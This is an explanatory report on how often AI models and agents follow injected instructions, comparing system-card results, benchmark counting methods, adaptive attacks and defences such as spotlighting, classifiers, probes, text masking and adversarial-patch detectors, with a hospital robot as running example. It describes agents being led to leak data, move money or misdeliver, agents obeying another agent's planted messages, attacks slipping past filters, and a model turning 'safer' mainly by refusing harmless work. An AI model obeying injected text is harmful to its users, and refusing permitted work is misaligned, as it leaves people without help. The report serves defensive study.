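Developers have since replaced most of the models in those demonstrations, and the newer ones follow injected instructions much less often in developers' published tests. The results appear mainly in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how their developers tested them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than its July predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post that quotes the card and the launch page, reports that Opus 5.5 also tied with another Claude model, Fable 5.1, for the lowest attack success rate on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

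Opus 5.5 is worse than earlier models in one respect, as it is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Digital Matters points out that software labels a fetched web page as a tool result, but pasted text arrives inside the user's message, so the model can only use the wording to distinguish it from what the user wrote. If a hospital operator pasted a supplier's email into a robot's task window, the email would reach the model as part of the operator's message.

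Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on 9 November, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The detailed figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, from July and September, are therefore slightly dated. A new model is not necessarily more resistant in every way, as the problem with pasted text shows.

### Three ways to count the same attacks

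The same set of attacks can produce three very different success rates. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. A scenario is one task with one harmful goal, such as getting an agent that sorts email to forward a private file. The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the 2,800 attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of the 14 scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The rate within k attempts is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts at a scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

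The rate per attempt is the rate within k attempts at k = 1, and the rate per scenario is the same measure at k = 200. A rate per scenario therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

It is tempting to calculate the whole curve from its first point. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^k. Published results allow a check on this formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5:

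| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before GPT-6 Astra, its estimate is almost twice the measured rate. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is roughly right at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred.

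The formula fails because it assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. If attempts instead succeeded 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios, and never in the rest, one attempt would succeed 0.22 × 0.14 = 3.1% of the time and 15 attempts would succeed 0.22 × (1−0.86^15) = 20% of the time, which matches both of Sol's figures. Real scenarios surely vary more smoothly. But any unevenness makes the success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or never will. In this hypothetical example, the rate could not exceed 22% after any number of attempts, whereas the formula predicts 96% after a hundred.

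So the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who doesn't learn from failure. One who studies each failed attempt may do better on the tenth try than on the first, and we can't predict how much better from the first-try rate.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built its indirect prompt injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It ran a competition to find attacks on leading models in 28 scenarios that involved coding, using software tools or operating a computer through its screen. Participants tried to cause irreversible harm by leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or moving money. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

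Because of this selection, the attacks are stronger than a hostile line in a typical web page, so the success rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. But the attacks are also fixed, so a model released after the competition faces attacks that people developed against other models and have not adapted to it.

Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the less capable GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference probably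 didn't favour Claude. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the rest, because it was one of the competition's targets and so faced attacks written against it.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, too late for that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition. Sol appears in both cards, and its rate was 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards off.

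Astra's rate on the larger set is a little under a third of Sol's. A third of Sol's 20.0% on the smaller set would be between 6% and 7%, which would still leave Opus 5 ahead. However, this rough estimate assumes that the ratio between the two OpenAI models stays the same when the attacks change, and there isn't much reason to believe that. A reliable comparison would require running Astra and Opus 5 on the same attacks under the same conditions.

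OpenAI also attacks its models with an automated system called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so the attacks had a success rate of 0.21% per query. If a query counts as one attempt, the formula gives at most about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. So Gray Swan's attacks must be harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's. One likely reason is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist that kind of attack.

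Old benchmarks are little help in tracking progress. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark and OpenAI has retired two of its own tests because recent models scored close to the maximum. Such scores may mean that models have become safe or only that the attacks have become familiar to them.

Google has published less than the other two companies. The Gemini 3 model card described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates for each kind of use, as VentureBeat noted in a comparison of the three companies.

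### Coding, computer use and browsing

For Opus 5, Anthropic also gives separate results for three kinds of work. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, people whose job is to break systems before criminals do. These are the results with extended thinking, meaning that the model reasons at length before it acts:

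| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

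Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate per attempt but at very different rates per scenario. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or 15 attempts, all in the same scenario. If those successes had been spread at random over the 14 scenarios, about nine would have had at least one. The 0.54% average therefore combines a 7.5% success rate in one scenario with zero in the other 13.

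The count of scenarios also has a weakness, because one lucky attempt in 200 is enough to change it. When Anthropic turned on its safeguards for Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Small counts like these vary by chance, so the safeguards are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable. A developer who published only one of the two measures could make the same safeguards look mildly useful or mildly harmful.

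The coding and computer-use tests used safeguards that Anthropic calls probes, which inspect the results of tool calls and flag apparent injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 1,290 attempts, although the true success rate could still be above zero.

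Auto mode made more difference than the choice of model. Without it, browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, with at least one success in 71 of the 129 scenarios. No attacks succeeded with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, the success rate was 31.5% without auto mode, and only one attack succeeded with it. The results without safeguards are more relevant to companies that buy access to one of these models and build their own software around it, because they may not get the same protection.

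A model's resistance to attacks in one kind of work is also weak evidence of its resistance in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in the coding test, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded, but among the least resistant in the browser test. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models in the browser test without safeguards, with an attack success rate of 0.93%, but did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at computer use. Extended thinking cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. The tests also used different attackers, so the kind of work may not explain all of these gaps.

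OpenAI's card also describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI classes this as unintended communication between agents, but it is also indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, whereas a single attack from Gray Swan's set worked on it 3.1% of the time. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but it suggests that Sol was much more likely to follow instructions that seemed to come from another agent than those in a hostile document. Designers of fleets of robots that exchange messages should probably test for this separately.

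### Why some studies report success rates above 90%

Studies of adaptive attackers report much higher success rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep success rates near zero. *AdaptiveVPI* (November 2026), which used 360 test pages, reports a mean success rate of about 92% across 21 defence configurations.

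How can these figures and Opus 5's 2.0% both be right?

The answer depends largely on how successes are counted. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 without extended thinking succeeded in 17.4% of attempts, but 38 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 tries. The attack success rate could accurately be reported as either 17% or 95%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. Before comparing a study with a system card, a reader needs to know how many tries the attacker had and whether one success was enough.

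Attack success also depends on the model behind the defence. A study that adds a filter to a model mainly measures the filter. If the model obeys nearly everything that gets through, an attacker who beats the filter will usually succeed, even if another model would have ignored the same text. Switching models alone can greatly change the success rate. In the same 40 coding scenarios, Shade succeeded in 17.4% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Opus 5, with both models running without extended thinking or safeguards. An average over many defence configurations is therefore useful for judging those defences, but it shouldn't be read as the failure rate of the newest model.

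The results also differ in what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence they were testing. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark are fixed, and in the coding test Shade had refined its attacks on earlier models before it was used on Opus 5, so those figures partly measure how well old attacks transfer to a new model. The computer-use test is more demanding because Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. When it published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a bounty programme in which outsiders attack the model directly, and the card has no results from that programme.

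Anthropic's tests also favor the attacker in other ways. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and software, can't practice on them, and risks being noticed after a few dozen failures. An attacker who can buy the same robot has an advantage over one who can't, because they can practice on it in private.

These differences are large enough to explain most of the gap even if all the results are correct. The studies with rates above 90% don't show that a current Claude or GPT model would follow the instructions on nine out of ten hostile web pages, and the low rates in the system cards don't refute those studies. The low rates show that a model withstands known attacks, one automated attacker, and some professionals with a limited number of tries. They show much less about what a skilled attacker could achieve in a month of work on one model in one product, and it seems wise to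 plan for that attacker when designing a safety-critical machine.

### No published test on a physical machine in either card

In the injection tests in the Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cards, the attacks arrive through files, web pages, tool results and screens, and they target data, money and computer systems. None of the tests involves a robot, a vehicle or any other physical machine.

Anthropic's browser test comes closest to the hospital robot's situation, because the model has to read some of the attacks from screenshots, as the robot reads a notice through its camera. But a model may have learned to treat requests for passwords or payments on a web page as suspicious, whereas the notice about Station 103 is an ordinary request. A model could therefore do very well on Gray Swan's benchmark and still take the package to the wrong station.

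Where the camera image appears in the prompt may also matter. If the robot's software supplies the image as a tool result, it comes with a label showing that it is from outside. If the software attaches the image to the operator's message, the words on the notice arrive much like pasted text, which is where Opus 5.5 got worse. No published figure connects the two cases, but the robot's engineers can choose where the image goes and could test both placements.

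A robot also might not run the most resistant model. Fast, cheap models suit machines that have to react quickly, but the less capable GPT-5.6 models were easier to attack, and Luna's attack success rate was more than twice Sol's. This may be changing. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

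Repeated exposure makes the average rate especially misleading for a robot, because an attacker who posts a notice on a wall gets another try each time the robot passes it. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot does 14 kinds of job and has the same pattern of weakness as Opus 5 in the computer-use test. Attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in one job and never in the other 13. The average is 0.54%, and 20 passes at that rate would give the attacker about a 10% chance of success. But the chance is actually 1−0.925^20, or 79%, if the robot is doing the vulnerable job, and zero if it is doing any other. This calculation is still too simple because it treats each pass as an independent try. Shade could vary its attacks, but a notice stays the same, so a particular notice may work on almost every pass or on none.

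A manufacturer therefore can't use a rate from a system card in a robot's risk assessment. It would have to test its own robot with the model, camera and prompt it intends to sell. It would also have to report the number of tries and the results for each job, with separate rates for planning and execution. A hospital could reasonably ask for those results before letting the robot carry medicine.

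## Can hostile text be filtered out before the model acts on it?

An obvious precaution against hostile text is to remove or mark it before the model reads it. Filters range from a few lines of code that delete odd characters to classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. Most of them examine only the passage itself, which is not enough to determine whether the hospital robot should act on the notice about Station 103.

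### Cleaning characters and restricting fields

The simplest filter works on single characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look alike and some that are invisible on a screen, but a model receives all of them. Software can convert look-alikes to one standard form, delete invisible characters and remove any string that the system uses as a role marker. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers who add their own marker character choose one that ordinary text never contains, and delete it from incoming text if it appears anyway.

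These steps take little computation, although deleting every invisible character would damage some Persian and Hindi text. But they don't check meaning, so a hostile sentence in ordinary letters passes unchanged. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) simulated a robot that takes instructions through a camera or microphone and drives to one of two zones. One attack imitated the markup that separates the parts of a prompt. When a speech synthesiser read it aloud, the robot's speech recogniser lost the markup and garbled much of the rest, with a word error rate of 92%. The robot still followed the injected instruction in 29 of 30 runs.

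A stricter approach is to pass no free text to the model. A program extracts the facts the task needs into typed fields, which accept only certain values, such as a station number from a list or a status of "open" or "closed". An attacker can't argue or impersonate anyone in a field that holds a number. But ordinary code has to enforce the restriction. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a version written into the prompt, with a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse everything else. It gave inconsistent protection against indirect attacks.

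Typed fields control the form of a value but not its truth. "Station 103" is a valid entry in a field for stations. In another of Dorzhiev's experiments, the attacker sent false readings from the robot's distance sensor, which the software summarised as eight directions, each either clear or blocked. The robot turned or stopped as the attacker wanted in all 90 runs, and there was no suspicious sentence for a text filter to find. (This attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages and, as Dorzhiev concedes, could have used it to command the motors directly.)

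### Marking text as untrusted

Software usually has a record of which passages came from a web page or an email, even though the model may lose track of their origin. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced, changes such a passage so that its origin is obvious throughout. The mildest version puts delimiters around the passage. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, and encoding rewrites the whole passage in a scheme such as base64, which the model has to decode. In each case, developers use the system prompt to explain the change and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

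Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple attack. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero in a summarising task. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that attacks they optimised against a Gemini 2.0 model with spotlighting still succeeded 65% to 82% of the time. They also found that their version of spotlighting, which inserts a special token every eight characters, works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile text. If so, the model mostly had trouble reading the text as an order, rather than learning where it came from. They expect weaker protection in languages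 such as Chinese, so a test in English is not enough for a hospital with multilingual signs. The inserted tokens roughly double the length of the untrusted text, typically adding 100 to 200 tokens.

A developer can also warn the model. *CARI* (2026) compared two warnings for coding agents that met hostile text in the output of failed software tests. Under a general warning that such output might be misleading, attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that restricted whole classes of sensitive action reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But Claude's completion rate for harmless requests also fell from 100% to 60.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 88.7% to 20.7%. The smaller model became safer largely by refusing to work, which would be a serious drawback in a machine that delivers medicine.

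Spotlighting and warnings both leave the decision to the model, and the software can't know whether the model will take any notice.

### Classifiers

A classifier outside the model scores each passage, and the software blocks the passage or raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Anthropic pairs its browser agent with classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a web page.

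Classifiers often do much worse on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2, a dedicated detector, caught 37.3% of indirect injections, and Llama Guard, a more general safety classifier, caught 27.4%. A language model used as a judge can do better or worse depending on how the question is worded. Across four wordings, its detection rate ranged from 11%, with false alarms on 1.4% of harmless prompts, to 93%, with false alarms on 18.9%.

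Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their classifiers, which caught most attacks on two Gemini 1.5 models but also flagged 31.1% of harmless cases with one model and 82.1% with the other. The harmless cases were spam emails, and the researchers suspect the classifier was flagging them as objectionable content, which it had originally learned to detect. Spam is an unusually hard test, but a classifier that flags this much of it is detecting something other than injection.

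### Probes on the model's internal activity

A probe like the one Ye and colleagues trained can also serve as a filter. It adds little computation because the model already produces the activations that the probe reads. However, a company that rents a model usually can't access those activations.

Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes in the standard way on six open models doing simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The baseline did well because attacks in the test data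 tended to arrive at predictable moments and to make the text longer.

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the attack. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%, while the probes still caught most of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications new to the probes, false alarms stayed low, but detection of attacks without special formatting fell from 95% to 58%.

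Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found the same weakness with images in an earlier study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They trained a probe to spot web screenshots containing a hostile banner. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.998, which is nearly perfect, but could not reliably distinguish the hostile banner from the same banner filled with gibberish. With only 20 test cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the high AUC did not show that the probe recognised hostile content.

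In familiar applications, even the improved probes wrongly flagged a third of instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. This is the most relevant result for robots, because places like hospitals are full of signs with instructions to wash hands, keep doors shut and report to reception.

### Signs, labels and notes

A text filter that deletes invisible characters or replaces spaces cannot work directly on a photograph. Optical character recognition (OCR) must first find the writing in the image and convert it to characters, and the filter can act only on the writing that OCR finds.

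Samarakoon and colleagues, whose robot arm deferred to printed notes, also tested three defences. Prompt hardening tells the model to ignore instructions in the scene. Two-stage verification sends the photograph, the operator's command and the proposed plan back to the same model in a fresh conversation, and asks whether the plan follows the command. Text masking finds all writing with OCR and covers it with a plain colour. Each figure below is the share of 1,800 trials in which the model chose what the attacker wanted:

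| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt hardening | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages include some complete failures. Even with the hardened prompt, GPT-4o obeyed two of the 20 notes every time when the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule. Verification can also fail, because the verifier looks at the same photograph and reads the same note. On Gemini, the attacks that got past it were mostly notes that posed as safety information. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their email and calendar tests by hiding the untrusted text from the checking model, which saw only the user's request and the proposed action. This was the strongest defence they tested, though they warn that it may miss an attack that closely resembles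 the user's own request. A change of delivery address could be such a case.

Masking scored perfectly, but the task suited it because the robot never had to read anything and every note was printed and lay in the same place. None of the defences reduced the model's accuracy when the note was harmless, so the test couldn't measure how masking would affect a robot that needs to read. Samarakoon and colleagues mention shelf markings and medication labels as text a robot may need. If all text were masked, a car could not read speed limit signs, and the hospital robot could not check the name on the package.

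One compromise is to mask only suspicious text. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for smart glasses, which might tell a blind person whether the way ahead is safe. OCR finds each piece of text, a small language model scores how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and the software blurs anything that scores above 0.7. Without the filter, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time in three of six kinds of task. With the filter, the rate was 12% to 15%. The highest rate with the filter for any of the twelve models was 23%, for a Claude Sonnet model asked about safety. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each task used only 26 photographs. The hostile text was also fairly blatant, which probably made it easier to catch.

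### The RIPA firewall

Dorzhiev's firewall inspects text from the simulated robot's camera and microphone, using a set of rules to check for suspicious words and formatting. If nothing matches, the text goes straight to the robot's model. The firewall immediately blocks text that names both of the robot's zones and sends other suspicious text to a small language model, which classifies it as safe or malicious. The firewall also blocks the text if an error occurs during this process.

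Before Dorzhiev added the firewall, attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time on average across five models. Afterwards none of the known attacks worked, which is unsurprising because the rules covered their patterns. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised messages 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%) redirected the robot. All 58 came from two messages, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30. One used a synonym missing from the word list, and the other disguised its characters. The rules passed both as clean, so neither reached the judge.

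Much of the filter's effect came from the rule about naming both zones. The rule is crude, but it checks whether a message might change the destination, which is more useful than checking whether the message sounds malicious. The same rule would block the notice about Station 103, but it would also block a directory of all the stations on the floor.

The firewall raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but each command named only one zone, so the rule about two zones could not have wrongly blocked any of them. The test was also very small. A filter that wrongly blocks 14% of harmless commands would still pass it about one time in twenty.

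Neither Dorzhiev nor Samarakoon and colleagues report how much delay their defences add. Two-stage verification needs a second call to the model, so it might roughly double the time the model takes during planning. According to Kale and Vishwanath, a language model takes around a second to check each item, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels a metre. A classifier can run while the main model is planning, as Shi and colleagues point out, but the robot still has to wait for the classifier's result before acting on the plan.

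### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a robot reads 10,000 passages a day, one of them hostile, and its detector catches 99% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it will flag about 100 harmless passages and, on average, 0.99 hostile ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

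If each alarm stops the robot until someone checks the camera image, the robot stops every 14 minutes around the clock. At three minutes per check, staff would spend five hours a day releasing it. They would probably soon start releasing it without looking, so even correct alarms would give little protection. Anyone could also halt deliveries with a note designed to trigger the detector.

The false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need to run about 30,000 harmless passages through the detector without an alarm. This robot reads that many in three days, so the test is feasible, but it requires far more than 20 commands.

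If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about one false alarm a day would remain, and the two checks together would still catch 98% of attacks. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a sign that reads like an order may trigger both detectors. The robot would also see many of the same signs every day, so staff could approve a sign once instead of dismissing it repeatedly, provided the robot could detect any later changes to it.

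### Who may give the order?

A more basic objection is that these filters judge what a text says, when whether it is an attack can depend on where it came from. Hines and colleagues describe a request to transfer fifty dollars to an account, which is harmless when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a document. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks, includes a filter that asks a guard model whether a text tries to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. The reasonable answer for the notice about Station 103 is no, so the filter would let it through.

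A filter that checks only the text can't always tell hostile instructions from legitimate ones. Suppose a ward manager puts up a notice on Monday because Station 101 has closed, and a thief puts up an exact copy on Tuesday. The filter must treat both notices alike, so it will be wrong on one of the days. Better wording can't fully solve this, and more training data doesn't help, because the information that separates the two cases isn't in the text.

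*AlignSentinel* (2026) does better by sorting text into instructions that fit the agent's task, instructions that conflict with it, and text that contains no instruction. This should reduce false alarms from hand-washing signs, and it might catch the notice about Station 103, since the operator asked for Station 101. But it would presumably flag the ward manager's genuine notice too. Deciding whether a notice's author was entitled to change the order requires information from outside the text, such as a label recording its source or a rule about who may change a destination.

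I think the objection is right about what a filter can decide, but filters can still help. Many attacks are recognizable, and blocking those forces an attacker to do more work. Shi and colleagues could build a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 model for less than $10. When a classifier examined the retrieved text and the model's response, their best attack succeeded in about 15% of cases, even after they adapted it. Some of that protection may have come from flagging too much, given the same approach's record with spam.

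A filter mainly makes it harder for an attacker to find the first message that works. Once someone has found it, every robot with the same filter may be vulnerable, and a printed notice costs almost nothing to copy.

Filters also produce records that could help investigators, such as the text and camera image that set off an alarm. If several robots recorded the same suspicious notice, security staff would have reason to inspect it. An alarm that only saves an image can be wrong a hundred times a day without doing much harm, so its threshold can be much lower than that of an alarm that stops the robot.

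## Can altered images and sensor signals be detected?

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, such as one printed on a sticker, that makes a model misread the scene. A text filter can't catch it because it contains no text. To detect one, software can look for traces of tampering in the image or compare the image with information the attacker can't alter.

### How the defences work

The simplest defence is a detector, a second classifier trained to tell normal images from altered ones. It learns the traces of known attacks, so an attack that leaves different traces may get past it.

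Other defences change every image before the model receives it. Software may compress the picture, blur it or reduce the number of colours, which can destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. In purification, a generative model redraws the picture as it would probably look without the attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that most simple transformations gave some protection against altered traffic signs when applied strongly, but describes them as impractical for real vehicles.

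Software can also run the model on both the original image and a transformed copy, and raise an alarm if the answers differ. The model should still classify a normal stop sign as a stop sign after light smoothing, whereas smoothing an altered one may cause the model to classify it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) uses this test. An attacker who knows about the test needs an image that the model misclassifies the same way both times.

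Patch defences look for the patch, then cover it or fill it in, much as text masking does with printed notes. Some search for areas with unusually sharp or irregular detail, while others use a trained model to outline the patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven such defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. When patches hid people from object detectors, the average precision (a standard score out of 100 for finding objects) was 31 without a defence and about 76 with each of the three best. Of those three, PAD took around 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most moving machines, while NutNet took less than a tenth of a second. NutNet restored the most performance despite being only average at locating patches, so accuracy at locating patches is a poor guide to how well a defence works.

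### The detectors of the 2010s

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten detection methods against attacks tailored to each one. Five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a stronger attack also defeated feature squeezing, a well-known method that compares a model's answers before and after the input is transformed.

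In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), a trained detector caught fewer than 2% of the attacks designed to evade it. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on such attacks, but each time they could produce new ones that it missed.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attackers, but these tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences that had already been tested this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

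Some detectors have held up better against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports that detection fell from almost 100% to 85% at worst. But the detector's creators ran those attacks themselves, as the creators of the thirteen failed defences had done. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could also substantially bypass the newer patch defences.

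### Patches in view of a robot arm

Patches are especially damaging to VLAs. In simulated tasks, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested patches that covered 5% of the camera image, as reported in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. OpenVLA, a VLA with downloadable weights, failed every task with their patch in view. Their defence trains the part of the model that processes images to represent a scene the same way with or without a patch. It reduced the failure rate under the same attack to 39% on the set of tasks where it worked best, but only to 91% on long tasks. Without an attack, the defence raised the failure rate by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

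Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches looked a little like robot arms. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, built a detector around a related observation, that patches which work across many tasks distort the model's perception of the robot itself. A patch can't change the readings from the sensors in the arm's joints, so the detector compares the two:

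1. From the joint angles, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position, software calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image.
2. It divides the image into cells and checks how much the model's internal representation of each cell resembles a robot.
3. It measures how far the robot-like cells are from where the robot should be, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

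The distance is D = √(Σ π_k d_k²), where π_k is cell k's share of the total resemblance and d_k is its distance from the nearest cell where the robot should be. If 90% of the resemblance is where the robot should be and 10% is on a patch eight cells away, D = √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells. After an alarm, the software masks the cells that contribute most to the mismatch, and the robot keeps operating.

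In simulation, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked images with OpenVLA and 93.8% with another VLA called π0, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. It also did well when Wang and colleagues added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene. Five detectors that used only the image did little better than guessing on most of those tests, so the joint sensors seem to provide information that the image doesn't.

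A false alarm rate of 1.7% per image would produce three or four false alarms in a task with 200 decisions. Each alarm only masks part of the image, and the success rate without an attack barely changed. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one stopped the arm.

Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, and the patches that evaded their detector did about as little damage as random noise. This is encouraging, but Tramèr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait until independent researchers have tried to evade it too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could miss a patch that makes the model confuse two objects without affecting its perception of the robot. For example, it would raise no alarm if such a patch made the robot pick up the wrong box of medicine.

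*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence it most, to find a patch. It then tries several ways of covering or blurring the suspicious area and keeps the one that works best. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0% to 53%, compared with 69% with no attack or defence.

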